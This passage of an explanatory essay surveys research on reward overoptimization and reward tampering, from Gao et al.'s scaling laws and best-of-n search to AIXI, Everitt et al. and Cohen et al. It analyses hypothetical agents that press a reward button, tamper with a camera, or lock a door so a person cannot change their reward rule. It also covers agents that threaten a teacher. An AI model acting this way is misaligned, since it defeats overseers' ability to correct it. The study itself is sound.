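The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at four times the divergence at its peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its own peak and returns to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the divergence there.

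Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit, which is weak support by itself. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also held at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 64 answers has an expected proxy score of about 3.3 and an expected true quality of about 1.7. Half of the apparent gain is error, but true quality still rises with every increase in n. True quality falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable on the unusual answers that selection favours. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer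 answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### How reinforcement learning differed from best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss. Best-of-n stays close to the initial model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also diverge in ways that affect neither score. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

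The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In the reinforcer argument, the update rule was enough to explain why the reward from DeepSeek's helpfulness model rose while the policy's programming performance fell. Best-of-n produces the same pattern without updating the language model, so the model cannot have acquired a goal of getting reward. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about what a policy trained by reinforcement learning aims at.

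### Overoptimization in later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct alignment methods such as DPO and found that they overoptimize even without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

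The 2022 experiment left the effect of the amount of preference data unclear. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance and that more data helped after that, but they could not describe the improvement by a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A system that has learned from M comparisons and may diverge from the base model by at most K nats can then improve average quality by no more than

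$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. At 3.17 nats, the divergence of best-of-64, the first term limits the gain to 2.5 standard deviations. The true expected maximum of 64 normal draws is about 2.3. Once K exceeds the second term, extra candidates cannot raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

They tested the second term with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional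 to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

The same pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues imitated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to existing answers with high proxy scores, without training a policy. Their experiment therefore updates the 2022 best-of-n results but does not retest the PPO curve. Both experiments use a model as the gold standard, so neither measures that model's own errors in predicting what people want.

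Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, under a strict definition, it is nearly impossible to build a proxy that is safe however strongly a system optimizes it. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. If a system may choose any policy, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two reward functions is constant.

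Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards may serve better as aids to training than as specifications to optimize. They add that their definition is conservative, since a single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever find that pair. In the gold-model experiments, moderate selection against an imperfect proxy improved the answers, which supports their caveat.

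### Guiding an answer while the model writes it

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so it wastes computation completing those that went wrong in the first line. A program can abandon these early if it has a value model, such as PPO's critic, to score unfinished answers.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critic after training and used it for Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each token, their program, PPO-MCTS, explores continuations with the same kind of search rule as AlphaZero. The PPO policy suggests likely tokens, and the critic evaluates the resulting text. If a simulated answer is complete, the reward function scores it instead of the critic.

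PPO-MCTS starts each untried token at the critic's value for the text before it, rather than at the usual 0. A PPO critic can output values in the tens, so if the first token tried were rated 20, the search would keep choosing it over untried alternatives rated 0 and never explore them.

In one task, the model had to continue a negative opening in a positive tone, or the reverse. Search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive continuations and 26 for negative ones, compared with sampling from the same policy. Choosing the best of 50 finished answers by the critic's score helped little or not at all. In a chatbot task, human judges favoured the search's answers by 5 percentage points.

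This is further evidence that a PPO policy does not maximize its critic. Although the policy and critic came from the same training run, searching with the critic found much better continuations than the policy usually produced. The result also shows that some critics are accurate enough to be useful for search, unlike the mathematics critics, which picked the best of five reasoning steps at close to chance. The tone of a half-written sentence is presumably easier to predict than whether a partial proof is correct.

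If someone replaced only the final reward function, PPO-MCTS would pass the revaluation test only where its simulations reached the end of an answer. Elsewhere it would still follow the old critic, as AlphaZero follows its old value network in the opening of a game.

### Value-guided search on long reasoning

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They collected 2.5 million solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems. Many of these solutions continued another model's unfinished reasoning from a random point. They then trained a value model with 1.5 billion weights on these solutions to predict whether an unfinished solution would end in a correct answer.

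The program keeps several drafts at once. It has the language model write two continuations of each draft, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and uses the value model's predictions to choose which half to keep. When the drafts are complete, it adds up the predicted values of the drafts that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

This weighted vote can return a different answer from best-of-n, which takes the draft with the highest score. Suppose one draft gives the answer 12 with a predicted value of 0.9, and three drafts give 15 with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Best-of-n returns 12, while the weighted vote returns 15, whose values total 1.5. A single overrated draft can decide the result of best-of-n, but it has less influence on a vote. The vote did better than best-of-n at every budget Wang and colleagues tried, and guided search brought no comparable benefit when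 the program picked the single highest score at the end.

The table gives average accuracy on four American high-school competitions for a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each method except the first used a budget of 256 answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote, no scorer | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote, no search | 43.2% |
| Guided search with weighted vote | 45.7% |

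Repeated sampling and a simple vote, which use no estimate of reward, account for 20.3 of the 26.3 points gained over a single answer. The value model adds the other 6. A version that kept drafts at random during the search did worse than the guided one, so the value model helps during the search and not only in the final vote.

Guided search's advantage over a majority vote shrank with larger language models, to 5.9 points with 7 billion weights and 1.4 points with 14 billion. On AIME 2025, one of the four competitions, the larger model scored 59.6% with guided search and 67.0% with a majority vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may have differed too much from the text on which they trained the value model. That value model predicts how well the smallest language model would finish a solution. They recommend training a new one for stronger generators.

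### Why DeepSeek abandoned search

DeepSeek's researchers tried two kinds of learned guidance while developing R1 and gave up both. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping it. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a process reward model is open to reward hacking, like DeepSeek's other reward models, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

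DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. It prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps, searched for answers with the help of a value model, and trained both networks on the results before searching again. This is AlphaZero's training loop applied to text. But a piece of text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, which could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also could not train the value model, which guided every step of the search, well enough for the loop to keep improving.

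The paper gives no measurements for these attempts and states that their failure does not show the approaches cannot work. It also acknowledges that a process reward model can rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at run time. Its objections mainly concern using these methods in large-scale training.

A scorer could also have added little to a majority vote over R1's answers on AIME 2024, the benchmark DeepSeek used most. The vote raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of the problems. A perfect scorer choosing among those 64 attempts would therefore have gained only 3.3 points over the vote, or one problem out of 30.

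Value-guided search avoids DeepSeek's difficulty with defining steps because it cuts the text by length and learns from final answers. However, it does not train the language model on what the search finds, so its success doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account. *DeepSearch* (2025) returns to tree search during training, with automatically checked answers. Its search compares unfinished lines of reasoning across the whole tree instead of working down from the question each time. AlphaProof has been the clearest success of search combined with training, but it relied on Lean to check its proofs.

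### When the scorer rewards the means

Optimizing against a scorer can produce the wrong behavior even if the scorer correctly identifies promising situations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that mix the value of a state with the reward for being in it.

In the example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of -1 per step, and then a goal that gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. If the goal's reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step.

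Now suppose a learned scorer gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1 because that state leads to the goal. It scores the other two states correctly, and still rates the goal 20 times as high as the intermediate state. Under this scorer, completing rounds earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximizes the score therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result available.

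Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, produces this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Such mixing can easily arise when people supply the training data. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may choose the one with better prospects for later reward, but the standard method assumes the choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. If people compare single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function, plus a constant, and treats it as the reward.

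Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose scorer has learned from professional transcripts that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

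The theorem is about an agent that maximizes average reward over an endless run. It does not apply to best-of-n on a single question, where the program has no state to return to. But a program that searches over reasoning steps could make a related mistake if it added up the step scores. A solution with step scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 totals 2.3, while ten sensible steps at 0.5 each total 5 without reaching an answer. Value-guided search avoids this because it compares predictions for whole drafts instead of adding up the predictions along each one.

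A designer who wants to reward progress can instead base the reward on changes in value. Entering the intermediate state then earns a bonus, but staying there earns nothing extra. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell for a way to add such rewards without changing which policies rank highest.

### Where the maximum is, and where to correct a fault

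In best-of-n, the language model proposes answers, the reward model scores them, and ordinary code selects the one with the highest score. The code always ranks a high-scoring answer that fails the task above a lower-scoring one that completes it. If we count the score as the reward, the whole system meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, at least when choosing among the candidates. This does not contradict his prediction about what a network comes to value through training, because here a programmer wrote the preference for high scores into the selection rule.

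This division also determines how developers can fix the system. If the scorer overrates long answers, they can replace it, lower n or switch to a weighted vote, and the change takes effect on the next answer. If they had trained a policy on that scorer with PPO, they would have to retrain the policy. If the language model never proposes a correct answer, they need a better one, because a scorer can only select from the answers it is given.

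Developers can lose the advantage of an easily replaced scorer if they fine-tune the language model on the answers that the search selected. The model then learns to produce such answers without searching, including those that the scorer overrated. DeepSeek trained its model this way in its tree-search experiment. A new scorer would still change which answers the search selects, but the model would keep proposing the kinds of answers it learned from the old scorer's selections.

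## AIXI and other general planners: when the reward signal itself is the goal

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. It maximizes the reward it expects to receive over its whole lifetime, in any environment a computer could simulate, whereas a best-of-n program maximizes a learned score over a handful of candidate answers. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it to reason about what an extremely capable planner would do. It is the clearest case of an agent that aims at its reward signal, but fairly small changes to its design produce planners that do not.

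### Reading the formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k, AIXI takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. The last cycle is m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines AIXI's next action in a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts. Let $e_i$ stand for the observation and reward of cycle i together, and let 1:m mean cycles 1 to m. The first part gives a weight to every series of observations and rewards that might follow a series of actions:

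$$w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each q is a computer program that might be producing everything AIXI sees, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum includes only programs that would output exactly this series of observations and rewards when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The observations and rewards from before cycle k are already fixed, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that would have produced different ones.

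The second part uses these weights to choose an action:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The sums over e average that total over everything the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action given the actions and results up to that point. Sums and maxima alternate because AIXI receives the result of one action before it chooses the next. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action is chosen.

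In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits each input into an observation and a reward, and says the agent's goal should be to maximize the rewards it receives. He reasons that people will eventually supply those rewards and want to dictate what is good. But the AIXI formula has no term for what people meant by a reward, or for how it reached the agent.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. The same paper notes that AIXI is uncomputable. Finding the programs that fit the past would require running all of them, and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without producing the next output. Hutter defined a reduced version, AIXItl, which limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t. Its computing time grows as t·2ˡ, and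 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

### The button under AIXI

In the three-action example, a planner whose model already includes the reward button compares scores of 1 for tidying, 0 for waiting and 10 for pressing the button. It therefore presses the button on its first decision, without having tried it before.

AIXI starts without a model and has to weigh the possible ones. Suppose it has tidied and waited several times, has never pressed the button, and will face the same choice repeatedly. For simplicity, assume only two programs fit this history. In the shorter one, pressing the button gives a reward of 0. The other is five bits longer because it includes a rule that pressing gives a reward of 10. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so AIXI assigns a 1 in 33 chance that pressing the button gives a reward of 10.

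With one decision left, pressing has an expected reward of 0.30 and tidying earns 1, so AIXI tidies. With m decisions left, it can press once and then repeat whichever action proved better. This plan earns 10m if the button produces reward and m − 1 if it doesn't, while always tidying earns m. With four decisions left, the plan's expected total is 4.12, compared with 4 for always tidying, so AIXI presses.

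If we add a third program, the same length as the second, in which pressing the button destroys the agent and ends all reward, AIXI still presses it as long as at least five decisions remain. AIXI accepts a risk when the expected reward is large enough, and a long future makes many risks worthwhile. It doesn't try everything, which the convergence theorems that Turner rejected would require.

AIXI would also press if tidying earned no reward, so it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It also passes the revaluation test. If it finds that a maze box now gives a reward of 1 instead of 4, it discards every program in which the box still gives 4 and uses the new reward in its next plan.

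### Turner's concession

Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward. He expects it would kill people and then control its own reward signal forever (known as wireheading), unless the reward were something like a constant. But he considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit.

Hutter was less certain about AIXI itself. In a list of largely unexplored questions in his 2012 paper, he thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it might die and lose the long-term reward, but he expected it to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. His argument against hacking assumes that hacking is harmful, like a dangerous drug, so it doesn't apply to a button that the agent can safely press for the rest of its life.

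One reply to Turner is that people have built approximations of AIXI. The most capable that Hutter describes, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts observations and rewards with a method from data compression and plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Like AIXI, it chooses actions by predicted reward. But these games presumably gave it no way to interfere with the reward channel, so they don't test whether a stronger approximation would interfere with it.

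Like best-of-n, MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't contradict Turner's main claim, because programmers wrote the search over reward themselves. But his argument gives no assurance about planners that engineers design to search over reward.

Physical machines also differ from AIXI because their computation is part of their environment, and more computing power would not change that. Hutter's model gives the agent and the environment separate working memories, and neither can access the other's. AIXI can therefore influence the source of its reward, but not the computation that chooses its actions. A robot's computer is in the same room as the reward button, and the robot could damage or alter both.

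### A reward model that has never seen the button

A practical planner has to learn from limited experience what earns reward. Suppose engineers give it an accurate world model and train its reward model only on tidying and waiting. A counter on the wall shows the reward so far, and the world model correctly predicts how each action would change the count.

| Action | Objects put away | Rise on the counter | Reward in training |
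|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 0 | 10 | never tried |

A reward model that counts the objects put away fits the training data perfectly and predicts 0 for pressing. One that uses the counter's reading fits equally well and predicts 10. Linear regression, trained by gradient descent from weights of zero, would give each input a weight of 0.5, because the two inputs always had the same value in training. It would predict 5 for pressing, and the planner would press. If the two weights add up to 1, the planner would press whenever the counter's weight is above 0.1.

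The planner maximizes in the same way in every case, but its choice depends on an extrapolation that cannot be checked against the data. If the model predicts 0 for pressing, the planner never presses and never discovers the error. The CoinRun experiment had the same ambiguity, since nothing in the training levels separated the coin from the end wall.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

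Some planners can consult the reward function itself, the rule that turns a state into a reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of using it. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S when the rule has settings Θ. At time k, a planner can maximize either of these sums:

$$\text{received reward: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current rule: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

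The sum for received reward scores each future state by the rule that will apply then, while the sum for the current rule scores them all by the rule that applies now. Everitt and colleagues trace the second approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

Suppose the reward rule gives 1 for tidying and 0 for anything else, and pressing the button replaces it with a rule that gives 10 for everything. A planner that maximizes received reward predicts 10 from pressing, so it presses. A planner that scores futures with the current rule also predicts that pressing leads to an untidy room and a reward signal of 10, but it scores that future 0. It therefore tidies, even though its explicit planning predicts a larger reward signal from pressing.

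If more decisions follow, the planner also needs an assumption about how it will act once its rule has changed. Everitt and colleagues consider a planner that anticipates that its behaviour will change and one that plans as if it would keep following the current rule. The table gives each planner's scores with three decisions left. In the last two columns, a person is about to change the rule so that watering plants earns 1 and tidying earns nothing, but the planner can use its first decision to lock the door.

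| Planner | Press the button | Tidy three times | Let the person in | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes received reward | 30 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Uses the current rule and anticipates the change | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Uses the current rule and ignores the change | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both planners that use the current rule leave the button alone. The one that anticipates the change locks the door because it predicts that it would otherwise spend its last two decisions watering plants, which the current rule scores at 0. The one that ignores the change lets the person in. The planner that maximizes received reward also lets the person in, but it would lock the door if the new rule gave less than 0.5 for watering.

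Everitt and colleagues derive the same pattern for optimal agents in a small grid world. The designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function when the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it directly. An agent that maximizes received reward sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and anticipates changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent uses its current reward function but ignores possible changes, it collects diamonds as intended.

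These results depend on assumptions that a real system could violate. For example, the reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Using the current rule helps if pressing the button earns 10 by rewriting the rule. The planner will still press if the rule mistakenly gives 10 for a pressed button, or if the button feeds the rule's camera a false image that the rule scores at 10. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal for fooled sensors, which is to apply the rule to the agent's beliefs about the room instead of the camera image. An agent that has covered its own lens can still believe that the room is untidy, but the rule must interpret those beliefs correctly.

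Everitt and colleagues use the term "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Their analysis therefore assumes that the agent optimizes reward, which Turner disputes for trained networks, and it is most useful to people who design planners.

### Why an advanced planner might take over its reward

Many planners cannot consult the reward function and have to infer what determines their reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced planner of this kind would intervene in its own reward. Cohen illustrates the problem in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent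 as reward.

Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera records. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens, and it would receive a reward of 1 even if the box displayed 0.3. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis, because the camera's view does determine the reward.

The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its reward. It also assumes that the agent plans under uncertainty and runs an experiment when the expected benefit outweighs the downside, and that the downside of this experiment is small. The agent must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended. Finally, some course of action must allow the agent to secure the reward, and people must be unable to stop it.

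The bias would have to be very strong to prevent the experiment. In the button example, suppose the agent gives pressing a probability p of paying 10 every time and otherwise expects it to pay nothing. With m decisions left, a trial press is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{1}{9m+1}$$

With one decision left, p must exceed 10%. With 1,000 left, about 1 in 9,000 is enough. This helps explain why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia (planning only a short way ahead) as a possible remedy. They also discuss risk aversion. An agent that scored each action by the worst outcome it considered plausible would score pressing at 0 and keep tidying. The other approaches they review are imitating people, inferring goals from human behaviour, and quantilization, which picks at random from the better actions a trusted source might take. They have concerns about all of these.

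The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Even an agent that already receives the highest reward could presumably use more energy to make it slightly more certain that the reward continues.

Turner's objection applies to the argument's starting assumption, because Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. R1's training doesn't require it to form hypotheses about reward, so the argument would apply to R1 only if R1 had learned to plan this way. A planner that can consult its current reward function also avoids the ambiguity, since it doesn't have to guess the function.

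Another objection is that designers could tell the agent in words to make the world better. In the interview, Cohen replies that there is no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that selects suitable actions. Language models do act on written instructions, but an instruction is an input to a policy that was trained by other means. The policy's response depends on that training, and the instruction doesn't replace the training objective.

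### Planners that judge plans by learned values

An agent may also plan using a learned value function, without consulting its reward function or reasoning about where reward comes from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, describe such an agent. Its world model predicts the results of a plan, its value function rates them, and the reward signal gradually corrects the value function. Both think that the human brain works roughly this way and that future AI systems may too, but they disagree about whether such an agent pursues reward.

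In Byrnes's account, values attach to concepts in the agent's world model. When a reward is larger than expected, a simple learning rule raises the value of whatever the agent was thinking about, which could be food, friendship, a tidy room or sometimes the reward signal itself. The planner then pursues the things that have acquired value. Byrnes accepts that the planner and the learning rule together can be described as a reward maximizer, because the rule keeps pulling values towards reward. But he says the planner by itself generally isn't one. He says a robot might or might not want to seize a remote control with a reward button, and he would soften Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

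Byrnes expects that people have a weak drive towards their own reward signal, which competes with everything else they care about. Even a weak drive could lead the agent in the button example to press the button. Suppose it values a tidy room at 0.8 and each unit of reward signal at 0.2. Tidying earns 1 unit of reward and scores 1 in total, while pressing earns 10 units and scores 2, so the agent presses. If it instead valued receiving any reward at 0.2, regardless of the amount, tidying would still score 1 but pressing would score only 0.2, so it would tidy.

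Like Turner, Byrnes thinks an agent might avoid the button to keep its values from changing, and he compares this to people who decide never to try cocaine. The planner that locked the door protected its values in the same way. Byrnes also considers this behavior dangerous, because an agent that wants to keep its present values has a reason to sabotage the process that corrects them.

Herd argues that capable agents that plan do target reward. He reads Turner's argument as applying to trained habits, not to agents that predict outcomes and choose among them. Since a value function estimates future reward, he expects an agent to pursue reward more strictly as it becomes more rational and capable. He thinks people already pursue reward this way, but badly, because they imagine a few striking outcomes of each option and roughly average the predicted reward.

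Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life of maximally rewarding experiences. This looks like evidence against Herd, but he replies that the suffering of the loved ones they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would gain. A commenter pointed out that heroin would strongly excite the reward system of people who have no wish to take it. Herd answered that the same system also assigns a very low value to the expected withdrawal and ruin. He acknowledges that his case rests on theory instead of direct experiments.

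These refusals don't decide the dispute, because Byrnes and Herd can both explain them. The 1950s rat experiments that Everitt and colleagues cite don't decide it either. The rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation until they neglected food and sleep, but they had already felt the stimulation, so simple reinforcement could explain why they kept pressing. A better test would offer the agent a source of reward that it understands but has never tried, with no bad consequences that could explain a refusal.

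The button can be such a source. Suppose the agent's world model predicts that pressing it will produce a reward signal of 10, but its value function has learned to give high ratings only to tidy rooms and rates the plan at 0. On Byrnes's account, the rating of 0 determines the choice, and the learning rule can correct it only after a press. On Herd's account, a capable agent should recognize that 0 is a poor estimate of future reward and press the button. It would need a procedure that replaces the learned rating with the reward its world model predicts. AIXI needs no such procedure because its formula scores plans by predicted reward. Designers would have to add one to a learned planner, or training would have to produce it, and greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that either will happen.

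Herd also expects an agent's other motives, such as concern for people, to influence whether it decides to wirehead. This brings his view closer to Byrnes's, since such an agent would be judging the prospect of reward by values it already has.

### Reward as evidence

If a value function is an estimate, it could estimate something other than reward. In the conference talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that the brain's reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to maximize this quantity instead of the signal.

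De Font-Reaulx tries to reconcile two demands on reward. It should be simple enough to match the innate signals that teach an animal, such as its response to cheese, and it should also be what the animal ultimately tries to achieve. If innate signals were the goal, science and love would only be ways to trigger them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button. If acquired goals such as proving a theorem defined reward, something else would have to explain how people learned those goals. He avoids both problems by comparing reward to vision, where the brain uses the image on the retina as information about an object's distance, which is separate from the image itself.

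In his formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent receives a signal o and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid o, \text{history}) \propto P(o \mid s,a,s',\theta)\; P(\theta \mid \text{history})$$

The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected basic value. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same number.

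Suppose tidying has a basic value of 1, and the agent assigns a 1% probability to pressing the button having a basic value of 10 and a 99% probability to it having a basic value of 0. Pressing has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent tidies. Then someone else presses the button, and the agent receives a signal of 10. If the agent's model includes the fact that the wiring sends 10 whatever pressing is worth, the signal is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability stays at 1%. If the model leaves out the wiring, the agent may assign only a 1% probability to a worthless action producing such a signal. The probability that pressing is worth 10 then rises to about 50%, its expected value rises to about 5, and the agent starts pressing.

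De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind does not wirehead, because it treats a manufactured signal as misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. In the example, this depends heavily on the agent knowing where the signal came from. He also points out that simple value learning, without Bayes' rule, can converge on basic value if the signal is correct on average for every step and the agent keeps a table of values. The button's signal is not correct on average, so a simple learner would come to value pressing it at 10. His own example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

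Everitt and colleagues identified a problem with a similar AI design, in which the agent treats data from users as evidence about the reward function they intend. The agent never observes the intended function, so it can't learn from the data how the two are related. The designer has to specify that relation, and a mistake in it can make the agent ignore a valid correction. An engineer who built de Font-Reaulx's agent would likewise have to specify how signals relate to basic value.

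The agent's starting beliefs also matter. One possible hypothesis is that the reward signal itself has basic value. Cohen and colleagues argue that no signal could refute this hypothesis, and an agent that gave it enough weight would press the button even if it understood the wiring perfectly.

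## Planning that a policy learns by itself

Programmers wrote the search procedures in AlphaZero and MuZero, but a policy network's behaviour depends on weights set by training. If training can produce weights that implement a planner, we cannot infer how an agent chooses its actions from the fact that it learned by policy gradients. This possibility matters a great deal for Turner's argument in his 2023 note, because he limits it to certain training methods.

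### A network that adapts without further training

Gwern, who also argued with Turner about AlphaZero, illustrates the possibility with a simple game. In each round the player picks left or right, and one side gives more reward. He first imagines a network that receives no input and learns by REINFORCE. If left gives more reward, the network learns to pick left every time. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, it keeps picking left. Gwern agrees that reward is not this network's target.

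He then imagines feeding past rewards to a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network learns by the same REINFORCE update, and its weights stay fixed after training. When the sides swap, it picks the old side a few more times, gets no reward, and switches to the other side.

Bayes' rule shows when a good player would switch sides. Suppose the better side pays a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds and the worse side does so in 20%, and the sides swap once in 1,000 rounds on average. After a long run of rewards from the left, one unrewarded round is probably bad luck, and it raises the probability that the right is now better to only 0.6%. The next four misses in a row raise it to 2.6%, 9.7%, 30% and 63%, so the player should switch after the fifth miss. Training with REINFORCE pushes a recurrent network towards this behaviour, although the algorithm contains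 no model of the game.

The recurrent network passes the revaluation test, which R1 fails, even though both were trained with policy gradients. Gwern concludes that REINFORCE can produce an inner algorithm that optimizes reward.

In this example, the designer supplied past rewards as an input, whereas R1 never receives the checker's verdict on the answer it is writing. Quick adaptation alone also doesn't show that a network plans, because the network could behave the same way by following the rule "change sides after five misses in a row", which needs no model of the game and no estimate of reward. Gwern suggests that a simple rule like this could later replace the planner.

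Gwern also points to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can. Turner had cited evolution because it selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Both can be right, because Gwern is arguing about whether training can produce a planner, and Turner about what such a planner would aim at.

### Would training favour a rule about reward?

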